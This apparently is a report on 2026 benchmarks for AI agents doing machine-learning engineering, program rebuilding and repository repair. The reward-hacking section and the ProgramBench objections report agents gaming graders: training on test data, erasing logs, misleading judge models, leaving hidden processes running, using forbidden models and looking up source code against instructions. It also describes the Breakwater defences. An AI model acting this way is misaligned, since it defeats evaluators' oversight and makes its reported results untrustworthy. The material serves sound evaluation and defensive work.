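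The program that generates text and the program that trains the model give slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with the same weights. Opus 5.5 corrected for this by multiplying each token's contribution to the update by

w = min(p_train / p_generate, c),

where the two values of p are the probabilities from the two programs, and the cap c stops a few tokens from dominating. Like the large training frameworks, it also kept a 32-bit copy of the weights it was training, so that rounding would not erase small updates. Opus 5 avoided the rounding problem by raising the learning rate. Opus 5.5 made 111 updates in total but submitted the model from step 98, which it had selected using 56 tasks held back from training.

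Several weaker agents lost most of their training to errors that did not crash the program. Kimi K3 in Claude Code restarted each round from a 16-bit copy of the model, and the rounding erased almost every update. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex submitted a model after a single update, and its export code left out some of the trained weights. Seven of the eight agents based on open-weight models made no improvement that the developers could distinguish from noise. Small unit tests of the update and the export would probably have caught some of these errors, but the task gave no credit for writing them.

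Opus 5.5's model and the Miles model each solved 90 of the 173 test tasks, including 18 that the other did not. A sign test, which counts only the 36 tasks where the two differ, therefore shows no difference. This doesn't establish that the systems are equally good, because a rough 95% interval for the difference is about 12 tasks, or 7 percentage points, either way. For comparison, Miles improved the score by 15.5 points.

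### Whether the agents matched human engineers

The baselines are human-built systems, but no human engineers competed under the same conditions. For pre-training, the developers tried two published OLMo configurations on four GPUs for 12 hours and kept the better one. The recipe was written for much longer training. It used AdamW and lowered the learning rate from 10% of its peak to zero only in the last 1.3% of the run. An expert with 12 hours to prepare for this exact task would probably have changed both the optimizer and the learning rate schedule, since speedrun contestants had been using the Muon optimizer for two years. The Miles recipe came from a machine with eight H200 GPUs, and the developers had to adapt it to the new hardware and a different scaffold.

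The human baselines also had advantages. They used mature software that the agents couldn't download, and the pre-training baseline did about twice as much computation as Opus 5.5. It is impressive that Opus 5.5 did better with about half the computation, but the baseline it beat was a published recipe moved to an unusual budget. It is still unknown whether it can beat a specialist who has the same 12 hours.

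The starting code also helped. nanoGPT already contains a working model and training loop, so the pre-training agents redesigned a pipeline instead of writing every part from scratch. The reinforcement-learning task is closer to building a new system, but the benchmark still supplied the code that runs a single attempt and checks the result.

The number of runs is a larger source of uncertainty. The developers say GPT-6.1 Sol's results come from one run per task, and apparently so do the other agents' results. Evaluating one agent took about 350 GPU-hours. The time limits in the table allow up to 262 GPU-hours for a single attempt at all six tasks, so the total was too small for a second full set at those limits.

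In further runs of the serving task, Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at the medium reasoning-effort setting and the two highest, but not at low or high. Its income was $11.07 per GPU-hour at medium and $7.31 at high, so more effort did not reliably help. At the high setting, requiring Opus 5.5 to delegate work to subagents raised its income to $10.32. The same requirement cut GPT-6.1 Sol's income from $9.70 to $2.09, because the model kept patching the slow reference server instead of replacing it. These runs used different settings, so they don't measure random variation directly, but they show how much can depend on a single early design decision.

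Opus 5.5's lead on the scaffold task depends on one of the 15 results averaged into the score. Its scaffold fixed one more bug than Claude Code, and that bug added 0.067 to its score, more than its overall lead of 0.03. The pre-training result is much more reliable. The difference in loss was about 0.10, roughly 80 times the seed noise in the GPT-2 speedrun, and four agents using four different models all beat the baseline.

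### Reward hacking when the goal is open-ended

An open-ended goal gives agents more opportunities for reward hacking, because the grader must accept unfamiliar designs and often run the agent's own code. Reported rates vary widely. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to improve published results in existing research repositories, found that some agents raised the measured result without doing the intended work. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that the rate reached 47.9% in one family of agent configurations.

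The scaffold seems to have made a large difference. *DeltaML-Bench* reports cheating with a scaffold called Modular but none with another called ARG, which also raised GPT-5's success rate from 9.4% to 33.9%. Its developers warn that ARG may not prevent cheating elsewhere, and they have not yet tested which of ARG's features were responsible.

Even a low rate of cheating can distort a benchmark, because runs with cheating often score very well. METR found reward hacking in 7 of 164 attempts by OpenAI's o3 on one set of tasks, but counting those attempts would have put o3 far above human experts. Clear instructions sometimes help, but they aren't always enough. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which a simulated user kept pressing agents to raise a visible score, and explicitly telling the agents not to exploit the public labels removed most of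 the cheating. In *PostTrainBench*, however, agents trained on test questions even though they had been told not to.

*Singularity-Bench* also tested the security of its grading system. It began with Harbor, a widely used framework that runs the agent in a restricted container (an isolated software environment) and then checks its work in a second container with more privileges. Three language models proposed ways to cheat, and a fourth carried them out. Some of these attacks succeeded on all six tasks.

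Many of the attacks relied on the second container running code written by the agent. That code could look for the answers or change the score once it had the grader's privileges. Other attacks left a hidden program running after the agent's time was up, or replaced a standard software package that the grader trusted. The agents also needed a connection to their own language model, and some attacks used that connection to get forbidden help from other models.

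Adding a language model as a judge did not solve the problem. Some attacks erased the evidence from the agent's logs, which the agent could edit in Harbor. Others left the evidence in place but added an innocent explanation that misled the judge.

The developers built Breakwater, an extension of Harbor, to close these gaps. It checks whether the agent has altered any installed programs, stops any processes the agent left running, and blocks unauthorised calls to other models. It also records the agent's activity in a log that the agent cannot read or change. It runs the submitted code in a separate container with few privileges, away from the judge and the private answers.

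Breakwater caught every attack that its developers list, but they designed it knowing about those attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. The attacking agents had also been told to cheat, so the experiment measured how easy cheating was, not how often agents would choose to do it. The developers did see one unprompted case in an informal run, when an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tested its scaffold on models that the rules prohibited it from using.

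## Rebuilding ordinary programs: MirrorCode and ProgramBench

Grading is much easier when the agent rebuilds an ordinary program instead of a training pipeline, because the grader can run the original and the copy on the same input and compare what they print. Two benchmarks from 2026, MirrorCode and ProgramBench, work this way. In both, the agent can run the original program but cannot read its code, and has to write a new program that behaves identically.

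The first results from the two benchmarks seemed to contradict each other. In April, MirrorCode reported that a model had rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines. In May, *ProgramBench* reported that no model had fully rebuilt any of its 200 programs, the smallest of which has 212 lines.

### How MirrorCode works

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, developed MirrorCode with METR, which also funded it (Rein, *MirrorCode*, 2026). The April announcement covered a few programs, and the full benchmark followed in June (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

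Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page lists 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters, and programs for cryptography and compression. All of them run from the command line, where a user types a command and reads the text output. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program that it can run but not inspect. For example, if the documentation doesn't explain what happens when a user enters an impossible date, the agent can enter one and see. The agent has no internet access or third-party libraries, so it has to design and write everything itself, in a programming language that Epoch AI chooses.

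Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, which Epoch AI took from its own test suite, real-world data and inputs that a language model helped to write. A test passes only if the new program prints exactly the same text as the original, including any error messages. The agent can see about two-thirds of the tests and run them as often as it likes. The rest are held out, and a program counts as solved only if the new program passes every test.

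These rules block the obvious ways to cheat. A lookup table of expected answers, like the one that replaced a C compiler in *SpecBench*, would fail the held-out tests. A short script that passes every command to the original program would also fail, because the grader runs the submission on a separate system without the original. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded with the current scaffold.

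### What the models rebuilt

The best-known result is Claude Opus 4.7's rebuild of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, but this is only a rough guide because the range is wide and nobody timed a person on the task. Even two 40-hour weeks of an engineer's time would cost about $12,500, at the rate of about $156 an hour implied by METR's estimate for speedrun contributors.

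The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case of a rarely used command that edits dates. Gotree therefore counts as unsolved under MirrorCode's rule, although Epoch AI reasonably calls the result near-perfect.

At the June launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none fully rebuilt any of the largest. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool.

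One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. No model solved any program of that size, so this attempt presumably failed at least one test. It still shows that an agent can keep working on one project for nearly three weeks, which few benchmarks allow.

Epoch AI now runs a leaderboard with different settings, so its scores are not comparable with the launch figures. The launch results covered all 25 programs, usually with a budget of one billion tokens and no time limit. The leaderboard covers only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two languages (usually Go and the much less common Ada), with three attempts at each task. Each attempt can use up to ten billion tokens but must end within seven days, a limit that would have cut off the 19-day run. Leaving out the small programs should lower a model's score, while the larger token budget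 may raise it. Epoch AI still says MirrorCode is not fully solved.

### ProgramBench: 200 programs and hidden tests

Yang and colleagues wanted enough programs for a statistical study, so they automated most of the task creation. Their 200 open-source programs have a median length of 8,635 lines, and the longest has 2.7 million. They range from small utilities to the database SQLite, the PHP interpreter, and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video between formats.

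To prepare a task, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 compiles the original program and then writes tests by fuzzing, which means trying many different inputs automatically. The agent, which can read the source code, runs the program, records the output, checks which lines of the source have not yet run, and writes more tests to reach them. Yang and colleagues then discard any test that the original does not pass consistently or that a dummy program can pass. This leaves 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. On a sample of 100 programs, these tests ran 79.7% of the source lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests.

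The agent rebuilding the program gets only the compiled version and its documentation. It may use any programming language and has up to 1,000 steps and six hours, but no internet access. It never sees the tests.

Yang and colleagues tried nine models, with one attempt per program. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Programs that pass every test | Programs that pass at least 95% of tests | Average cost per program |
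|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | $0.33 |

About a week after the launch, Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved the benchmark's first task by rebuilding cmatrix, a small program that fills the terminal with falling characters like those in *The Matrix*. It succeeded at two settings for reasoning effort, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. At these settings it also passed at least 95% of the tests on 26 programs, or 13% of the benchmark, according to BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*. The models in the table ran at their default settings, so some of the improvement may come from the extra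 reasoning, but Lieret reports that GPT-5.5 also clearly beat Opus 4.7 when both used the highest setting.

These scores are from May 2026, and several stronger models have come out since. In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang guessed that a model would solve 80% of the programs in a year to a year and a half. He expected the last 20% to take longer because programs like FFmpeg are much harder to rebuild than a typical utility.

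### How the rebuilt code differs from human code

A rebuilt program can behave like the original but have a very different structure. Yang and colleagues compared the rebuilt and original code in the 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests. The median rebuilt program had 1,173 lines in 3 files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Agents also wrote far fewer functions, and made them longer. Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrote about a quarter as many functions as the human programmers, and its functions were 46% longer on average.

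Some of the shortness is probably misleading. An attempt that passes 75% of the tests may lack much of what the original does, and no test measures speed or memory use, which real projects often need extra code to improve. Agents also chose Python for 36% of all attempts, and Python usually needs fewer lines for the same job than Rust, Go, C or C++, the languages used for most of the originals.

The preference for a few large files is harder to dismiss. Human programmers divide a project into modules partly so that other people can find and change code later, but an agent gains nothing from doing so if its code only has to pass hidden tests. Yang said in the Snorkel AI interview that a model could one day solve 80% of the benchmark with single-file Python programs, and that users should still expect more of the model.

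The models also worked very differently. GPT-5.4 first explored the original program, then typically wrote nearly all its code in a single step. In 39.5% of its attempts, it never changed a file after creating it. Sonnet 4.6 switched between exploring and writing, and changed existing files about 18 times per attempt.

### Why the two benchmarks gave such different impressions

The launch evaluations of both benchmarks included Opus 4.7. It solved 56% of the tasks in MirrorCode and none in ProgramBench, so the difference in scores must come largely from the benchmarks.

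| | MirrorCode | *ProgramBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests that the agent can see | About 66% | None |
| Limits at launch | One billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and six hours |
| Cost of Opus 4.7's attempts | $251 for gotree | $3.81 on average |
| Tests needed for a full solution | All | All |

Program size explains only part of the difference in results. FFmpeg and PHP are far larger than gotree, so agents unsurprisingly failed to rebuild them in six hours. But *ProgramBench* also includes many small utilities, and its median program is about half as long as gotree. Two of MirrorCode's small programs have 931 and 984 lines, according to *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, a summary of Epoch AI's April report. Models reliably solved programs of this size in MirrorCode, but at first they failed to complete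 even the smallest programs in *ProgramBench*.

Both benchmarks require a solution to pass every test, which is much harder when the agent cannot see the tests. If a program has 770 tests and the agent has a 99.9% chance of passing each one independently, it passes them all 46% of the time. With a 99% chance, it passes them all about once in 2,300 attempts. Real failures come in groups, because one bug can break many tests. BestHub reports that Opus 4.7, at its highest setting, failed 19 tests on cmatrix because of two bugs, one of which concerned capital letters in colour names. A visible test would probably have revealed that bug, and the fix would have been trivial.

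The developers also present near misses differently. Epoch AI's main example of success is a program that failed one of 2,001 tests. In *ProgramBench*, the same result would count as unsolved and appear only in the column for programs that pass at least 95% of their tests.

Larger jobs show a similar gap between nearly finished and finished work. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), agents built 17 web products through a series of 241 feature requests. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans, but at most 65% of their finished products passed every plan. Here too, the share of fully working products rose quickly, from 3% to 53% on the public part of the benchmark over three releases of one model family.

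Opus 4.7 spent about 66 times as much on gotree as on the average program in *ProgramBench*, but agents rarely reached *ProgramBench*'s tight budget limits. In 98.1% of attempts, the agent stopped because it decided it had finished. GPT-5.4 made only 16 calls to its language model per program. Raising the limits alone would therefore have done little to improve the low scores.

The agents probably stopped because they had no sign that anything was wrong. A large budget is most useful to an agent that can find out what is still broken. A MirrorCode agent can run the visible tests, see that 40 of them fail, and keep working. An agent in *ProgramBench* has to invent its own comparisons with the original program, and once these all match, it has no obvious reason to continue.

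Where agents do get this feedback, more money seems to help. In April, Epoch AI limited attempts to one billion tokens, which cost about $550. It said that models were still making progress on the harder programs when they reached this limit (quoted in Axis of Ordinary, *Links for 2026-04-12*, 2026). It thought that with a higher budget, Opus 4.6 could plausibly rebuild Pkl, a programming language whose original code has about 61,000 lines. But in the June results, no model solved any of the largest programs, even with bigger budgets. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) was glad that models still could not solve the hardest tasks.

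Spending is also a weak indicator of which model is better. Sonnet 4.6 cost seven times as much as Opus 4.7 in *ProgramBench* and did worse. The Decoder reports that in MirrorCode, GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Opus 4.1.

Nobody appears to have run one benchmark under the other's conditions, for example by showing *ProgramBench* agents two-thirds of the tests, so the relative importance of these factors is still a matter of judgement. The visible tests seem the most important, because the agent can use them to see which behaviour counts and has a reason to keep working.

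### Objections to ProgramBench

Critics argued that some of the programs were impossible to rebuild from the materials provided. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, so it could test features that an outsider would have no reason to try. Yang and colleagues had anticipated this objection in their paper, arguing that the agent being tested can run the original program as often as it likes and so can discover any behaviour that a test requires. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the program's documentation.

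One critic then pointed to seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. Its tests use two subcommands that the critic says are missing from the supplied documentation. If that is right, the audit missed at least one case. An agent cannot try every possible word as a subcommand, so the reply that everything is discoverable is true only in principle. A single test of this kind makes a full solution nearly impossible, though it barely affects the share of tests passed.

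People may not do much better under these conditions. According to the summary of Epoch AI's April report, human programmers who attempted MirrorCode tasks without the tests also scored below 100%, because the documentation and the program alone did not fully specify the task. An exact copy has to reproduce the original's bugs, which no documentation describes. A score of zero on *ProgramBench* therefore can't show that the models were worse than human engineers.

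Yang doesn't think a person has to be able to finish a benchmark. He told Snorkel AI that he could not write FFmpeg in a month, but that a model might. He added that critics had also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. He sees the search for undocumented behaviour as part of the test, because an agent that explores too little will fail however well it programs. This is a fair defence of the benchmark as a test of exploration, but it is less convincing for tests of behaviour that no reasonable amount of exploration would uncover.

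Other critics asked why agents could not use the internet, as human programmers do. Yang and colleagues had given four models internet access and told them not to look up the source code. A panel of nine AI judges flagged 36% of Sonnet 4.6's attempts for cheating, 21% of Opus 4.6's, 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 1% of GPT-5 mini's. In most of these cases the agent had looked up the source code. The judges often disagreed. In one attempt, Sonnet 4.6 read the code of libraries that the original program used. Five judges called this cheating and four considered it legitimate. Yang and colleagues decided that blocking the internet was the only reliable rule.

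*ProgramBench* can also be too lenient. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* reports that most of the tests for cmatrix, the first program that any model solved, check command-line options. The few that concern the animation check only that something happened. A version with an ugly or broken animation could pass, so the model's solution may not be a faithful copy.

The same critic objected that each model had only one attempt at each program. To see how much this mattered, the critic ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash several times on three of the programs.

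| Program | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, repeated attempts | Opus 4.7, one attempt | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | GPT-5.4, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmatrix | 81%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| bedtools2 | 24%, 16%, 19%, 0%, 23% | 2% | 20% | 17% |
| doxygen | 0%, 34%, 18%, 24%, 23% | 35% | 16% | 30% |

The zeros come from attempts whose code failed to compile. Opus 4.7's 2% on bedtools2 may likewise reflect one unlucky attempt, because weaker models scored much higher on it. Comparisons between models on a single program are therefore unreliable.

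The averages over the whole benchmark are steadier, since good and bad luck partly cancel out over 200 programs. Yang included so many because case studies of one or a few programs have too little statistical power. For a fixed number of attempts, covering more programs usually gives a better estimate of a model's average than repeating the same ones. But covering more programs cannot show how often a model would succeed on a given one, which a user with one program to rebuild would want to know. The figures for the 95% threshold are also fragile, because 3.0% of 200 programs is only six.

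The company Vetto has since released *ProgramBench Vetted*, 50 tasks based on the same idea. Vetto added checks for duplicate tests, faulty environments, opportunities to cheat, and tests that demand behaviour an agent could not reasonably find. MirrorCode's developers had also put more effort into making each task fair, which is easier with 25 programs than with 200.

### Whether the models remembered the programs

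Both benchmarks use public programs, so the models probably saw the original code in training. In one of its four attempts at cmatrix, DeepSeek-V4-Flash put the original authors' names at the top of its code. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* takes this as a sign that models may have memorised the program, though the high scores could also mean the program's tests are easy.

Epoch AI tested for memorisation by checking whether models could reproduce the programs' original code word for word. Models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others that they did seem to have memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation does not dominate the results but may still contribute to them.

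This conclusion fits the evidence, since models rebuilt some programs they could not recite and failed to rebuild others whose code they partly remembered. But a model that cannot quote a program may still remember how it divides up the work, which algorithm it uses or how it formats an error message, all of which would help. Size could also confound the comparison if the memorised programs were famous ones that were larger and harder to rebuild. A cleaner test would use programs written after the models' training data ended, or ones that were never public.

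Yang and colleagues also tested for copying by requiring models to use a different programming language from the original, which should lower a model's score if it was mostly copying remembered code. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored noticeably lower, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other models changed little. The restriction pushed many attempts into Python, which may suit the GPT models better. The Opus models could have scored lower because they lost access to remembered code or because they had to use a less suitable language, so the experiment can't establish whether they were copying. It also can't detect a remembered design, which a model can reuse in any language.

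Vetto also points out that a model that saw some code in training may not be able to retrieve it when it sees only the program's output. Vetto compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions about B with A. The comparison is suggestive, but in most of these tasks the documentation names the program, which gives the model a more direct cue than the output alone.

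METR had a separate reservation about MirrorCode. METR needed longer tasks to measure the time horizons of AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. After the April announcement, METR staff said that MirrorCode had turned out to be unlike the tasks in their existing suite, and that models seemed to have solved part of it while it was still in development. Most software projects don't come with a finished program that can be run to find out exactly what the new one should do. The gotree result is therefore not evidence that Opus 4.7 could do any programming job that takes a person several weeks.

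### Exact answers and noisy ones

Training code differs from these programs mainly in how quickly and precisely an agent can check it. A command-line tool usually runs in a fraction of a second and gives the same output every time for the same input, so the agent can compare thousands of outputs in minutes, and a single wrong character reveals a bug.

The closest equivalent for a training pipeline would be to let the agent launch the original training job and read its logs without seeing the code. Each check against the original would then require a training run. The 14 hours that Opus 4.7 spent on gotree would be enough to train NYU's small model 21 to 28 times on one H100, but not to finish one run of the four-day GPT-2 reproduction. The results would also be less informative, because seed noise allows only statistical comparisons and a bug like OpenFold's missing templates may hardly change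 the outcome.

Some parts of a pipeline behave like ordinary programs. A tokeniser turns the same text into the same integers every time, and code that filters or joins documents can be just as predictable. A benchmark designer could test these parts as MirrorCode does, by letting the agent run the original but not read it and making thousands of exact comparisons. Comparisons of outputs and gradients can be nearly as exact, so only tests of how the pipeline behaves over a long run have to rely on slow and noisy evidence. High scores on MirrorCode are therefore encouraging evidence about the parts of a pipeline that an agent can check quickly, but much weaker evidence about its behaviour over a long run.

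## Repairing code in existing repositories: SWE-bench and MLOps-Bench

Researchers were testing AI systems on changes to existing programs long before MirrorCode and ProgramBench tested them on writing whole ones. The best-known test of this kind is SWE-bench. Its tasks are less like rebuilding a training pipeline, but researchers have used and scrutinized it more than any rebuilding benchmark, so they know much more about the flaws in its tests.

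### What a SWE-bench task contains

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench* from pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged into the main code, that resolved a reported issue and that came with new tests. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the change, and must write a patch, a list of edits to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs hidden tests of the fix, along with a median of 51 tests of the program's existing behaviour.

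The code has 438,000 lines on average, and the original fix adds or removes about 33 lines. Finding the code to change was a large part of the difficulty for early models. Claude 2, the best model in the first experiment, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search tool chose which files it saw. It solved 4.8% when it saw exactly the files that needed changing, and 5.9% when it saw little more than the relevant lines.

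An agent that rebuilds a training pipeline has no old code to search, but it must choose the architecture, including how the data loader passes batches to the model and which part of the program keeps the optimiser's running averages. A bad early decision affects everything it writes afterwards. A SWE-bench agent can follow the project's existing conventions instead. Many of the fixes are also small. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that OpenAI released in 2024, need only one or two changed lines.

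### From 2% to 81%, and out of use

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because some of the original tasks were unfair. Three software developers checked each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. Scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly. The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. That month, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting the score.

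OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. At least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail the issue never mentioned. For example, one test file imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution crashes if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One of these tasks comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, and its tests cover all three bugs even though the description mentions only one.

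The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark if all the unaudited tasks are sound. That is still well above the earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% left little real improvement to measure.

Some models did pass tests that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could recite a fix or details of a description for some tasks. In an interview for Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said the benchmark was starting to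 measure how well agents guess a function's name.

### SWE-bench Pro and stricter audits

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Deng and colleagues tried to prevent the naming problem by giving agents a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the classes and functions that the tests expect. This makes the tests fairer but leaves less of the design to the agent. Giving agents stubs in a rebuilding test involves the same trade-off.

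The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation of it in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI puts the share of broken tasks at about 30%. The engineers found overly strict tests and misleading or incomplete descriptions. They also found many tests that were too weak, and named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all public tasks.

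If 30% of the tasks are broken, the rest can contribute at most 70 points to a score, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points must come from broken tasks. Models may have passed those tasks by submitting incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted, making the same obvious choice as the original developers, or reproducing a memorized solution.

These audits took a lot of expert time. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried a method that needs less of it and looks only for tests that are too strict. Two language models read a task's description and tests, and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. On tasks classified using earlier evidence, both models flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro. In one flagged task, a date-selection tool crashes when a user enters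 an enormous year. According to the issue, the tool only has to stop crashing, but the test requires it to return exactly "0-0-0".

The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. The flagged tasks could just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for those tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed. Loosening a test can also let bad patches through, so they also had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that strict tests were rejecting correct work, though some of the 61% may still be wrong.

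The same benchmark also accepts wrong patches. Aggarwal and Hu describe an earlier project, SWE-ABS, in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions, changing the rank of all 30.

### Patches that pass but are not fit to merge

A patch can pass a project's tests and still not be good enough to merge. In August 2025, METR compared these two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, they judged that none was ready to merge.

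Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, so the agent had still done useful work. Four rejections out of four is weak evidence about the overall rejection rate, because it would happen about 6% of the time even if half of all test-passing patches were good enough.

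A larger study supports a figure of about half. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests. They came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR did not tell the maintainers which patches were AI-written.

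The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides every model's result by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the test-passing AI patches were not fit to merge. The problems ranged from untidy code to breaking something else or not resolving the issue.

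METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their patches after review. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which had been the most common problem in the 2025 study.

METR also had maintainers review a few patches that had failed the tests, and they found valid ones for only one of 27 tasks. This seems to conflict with the audits because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, whereas METR included older models, whose failures were probably more often due to incorrect patches.

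A repeat of METR's study with newer models is hard to find, so the figure of one half describes agents from 2024 and 2025. The closest successor is FrontierCode, which grades patches for 150 tasks with hidden tests and a rubric written by maintainers (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). A patch fails if it has any fault that would lead a maintainer to reject it. In June 2026, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reported that even the most capable models struggled, though Cognition sells a coding agent and so has an interest in how people measure such agents.

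### MLOps-Bench: machine-learning systems in production

Training code is usually one part of a system that also collects data, answers users' requests and checks for falling accuracy. Engineers call the work of running such systems MLOps. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether agents can change these systems without breaking them. It has 212 tasks in 31 public repositories. In one task, the agent has to change a system that forecasts healthcare waiting times so that it blocks any new model more than 2% worse than the old one.

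Few repositories have suitable issues, so a language model writes the tasks. For each task, it writes a requirement, a reference solution, a plausible but faulty solution, and tests that the reference passes and the faulty solution fails. Tran and colleagues used 25 tasks to develop this method and report results on the other 187. The "simple agent" in the table is a basic scaffold.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tests passed |
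|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 31.2% | 68.7% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 19.4% | 52.9% |
| Simple agent with GPT-5.5 | 16.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5% | 52.3% |
| Simple agent with Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5% | 39.2% |
| Simple agent with GPT-5.2 | 13.4% | 31.4% |

Of the 1,299 tests in these tasks, 736 check existing behaviour, so an agent that changed nothing should pass about 57%. Opus 4.6 passed 52.9%, so it must have broken a good deal that worked before, and its score probably doesn't mean the work was half finished. A single bad import can make every test in a task fail, and import errors, missing dependencies and timeouts account for 48% of its failed tasks. The failures are certainly clustered, because with about seven tests per task, independent failures at this rate would leave only about 1% of tasks complete.

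Several agents did worst on feature engineering, which turns raw data into a model's inputs, and on serving, which delivers the model's predictions. Claude Code and Codex did best on monitoring and, surprisingly, on tasks that span several stages. Each stage has only about 30 tasks, so small differences between stages mean little. Mistakes in feature engineering often raise no error. If training uses a customer's average spending over 30 days and the live system supplies the average over seven, the model still makes predictions, but they are less accurate.

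Tran and colleagues audited some of their own tests. Reviewers found that the tests for nine out of ten tasks covered the stated requirements. They also read ten patches by agents and judged all of them to be correct alternatives to the reference. If those patches had passed the tests, as seems likely, the tests accept more than one design. Finding out how often the tests reject correct work would require a review of failed patches.

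### Auditing the tests for training code

A rebuilding benchmark can have both kinds of faulty test. A test that looks for a parameter by name may reject a correct model, while a generous limit on the final loss may accept a pipeline with a broken data loader. Suppose a share p of submissions is correct, and the tests reject a share r of the correct ones and accept a share a of the faulty ones. The measured score is then

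S = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

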